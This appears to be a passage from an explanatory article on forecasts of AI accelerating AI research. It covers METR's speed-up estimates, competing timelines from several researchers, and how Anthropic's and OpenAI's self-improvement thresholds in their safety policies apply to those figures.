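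The group has changed its forecasts quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, automating software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even his version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 by November.

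Several of the group's methods gave dates in 2027. When the group kept only the model's simulations that matched the 1.7, the median date was February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending the staff's reported speed-ups gave mid-2028. Most of the methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be. If experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, the dates that depend on the 1.7 are too early.

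Others have drawn weaker conclusions from the same figures. Davidson now expects the full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is unsure whether progress would then keep accelerating. Cotra shows that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That result depends heavily on compounding, which METR's comparison of two growth rates can't establish, because a single step up to a faster, steady pace would produce the same figure of 1.9.

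Tadepalli does not expect superintelligence in 2027. He points out that METR's figures concern progress towards automating AI research, while AI that surpasses experts in every field may also need data collected outside the laboratory. He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals in public models, apparently without the strongest internal ones. If AI assistance were already decisive, the companies with the strongest internal models should have moved further ahead. This suggests that AI assistance is not yet decisive, but DeepMind also has a great deal of compute and data, and its unreleased models may still be behind.

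Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, doubts that faster development would transform the world as quickly as such forecasts imply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Arvind Narayanan argue that the effects of AI depend on how fast people build products with it and change their organisations to use it, which has taken decades with earlier technologies. On this view, a doubling on an index of well-specified tasks is weak evidence of how fast a hospital or a court will change. This objection applies more to the forecast that AI will soon automate all white-collar work than to METR's estimate, since AI companies can adopt their own models almost immediately.

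### Thresholds in company policies

These estimates have practical consequences because some AI companies have promised stronger precautions once AI speeds up their own research by a set amount. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of AI research is plausibly the cause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined its highest threshold for self-improvement partly as achieving the equivalent of a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

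A speed-up threshold of 2 is hard to apply when the estimate is 1.9 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. That version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the company could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

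Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how one reads the policy. If AI alone has to double the pace, a 1.7-fold speedup is not enough. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that the pace has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, and concludes that Anthropic appears to have met both conditions already. In its filing to go public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.
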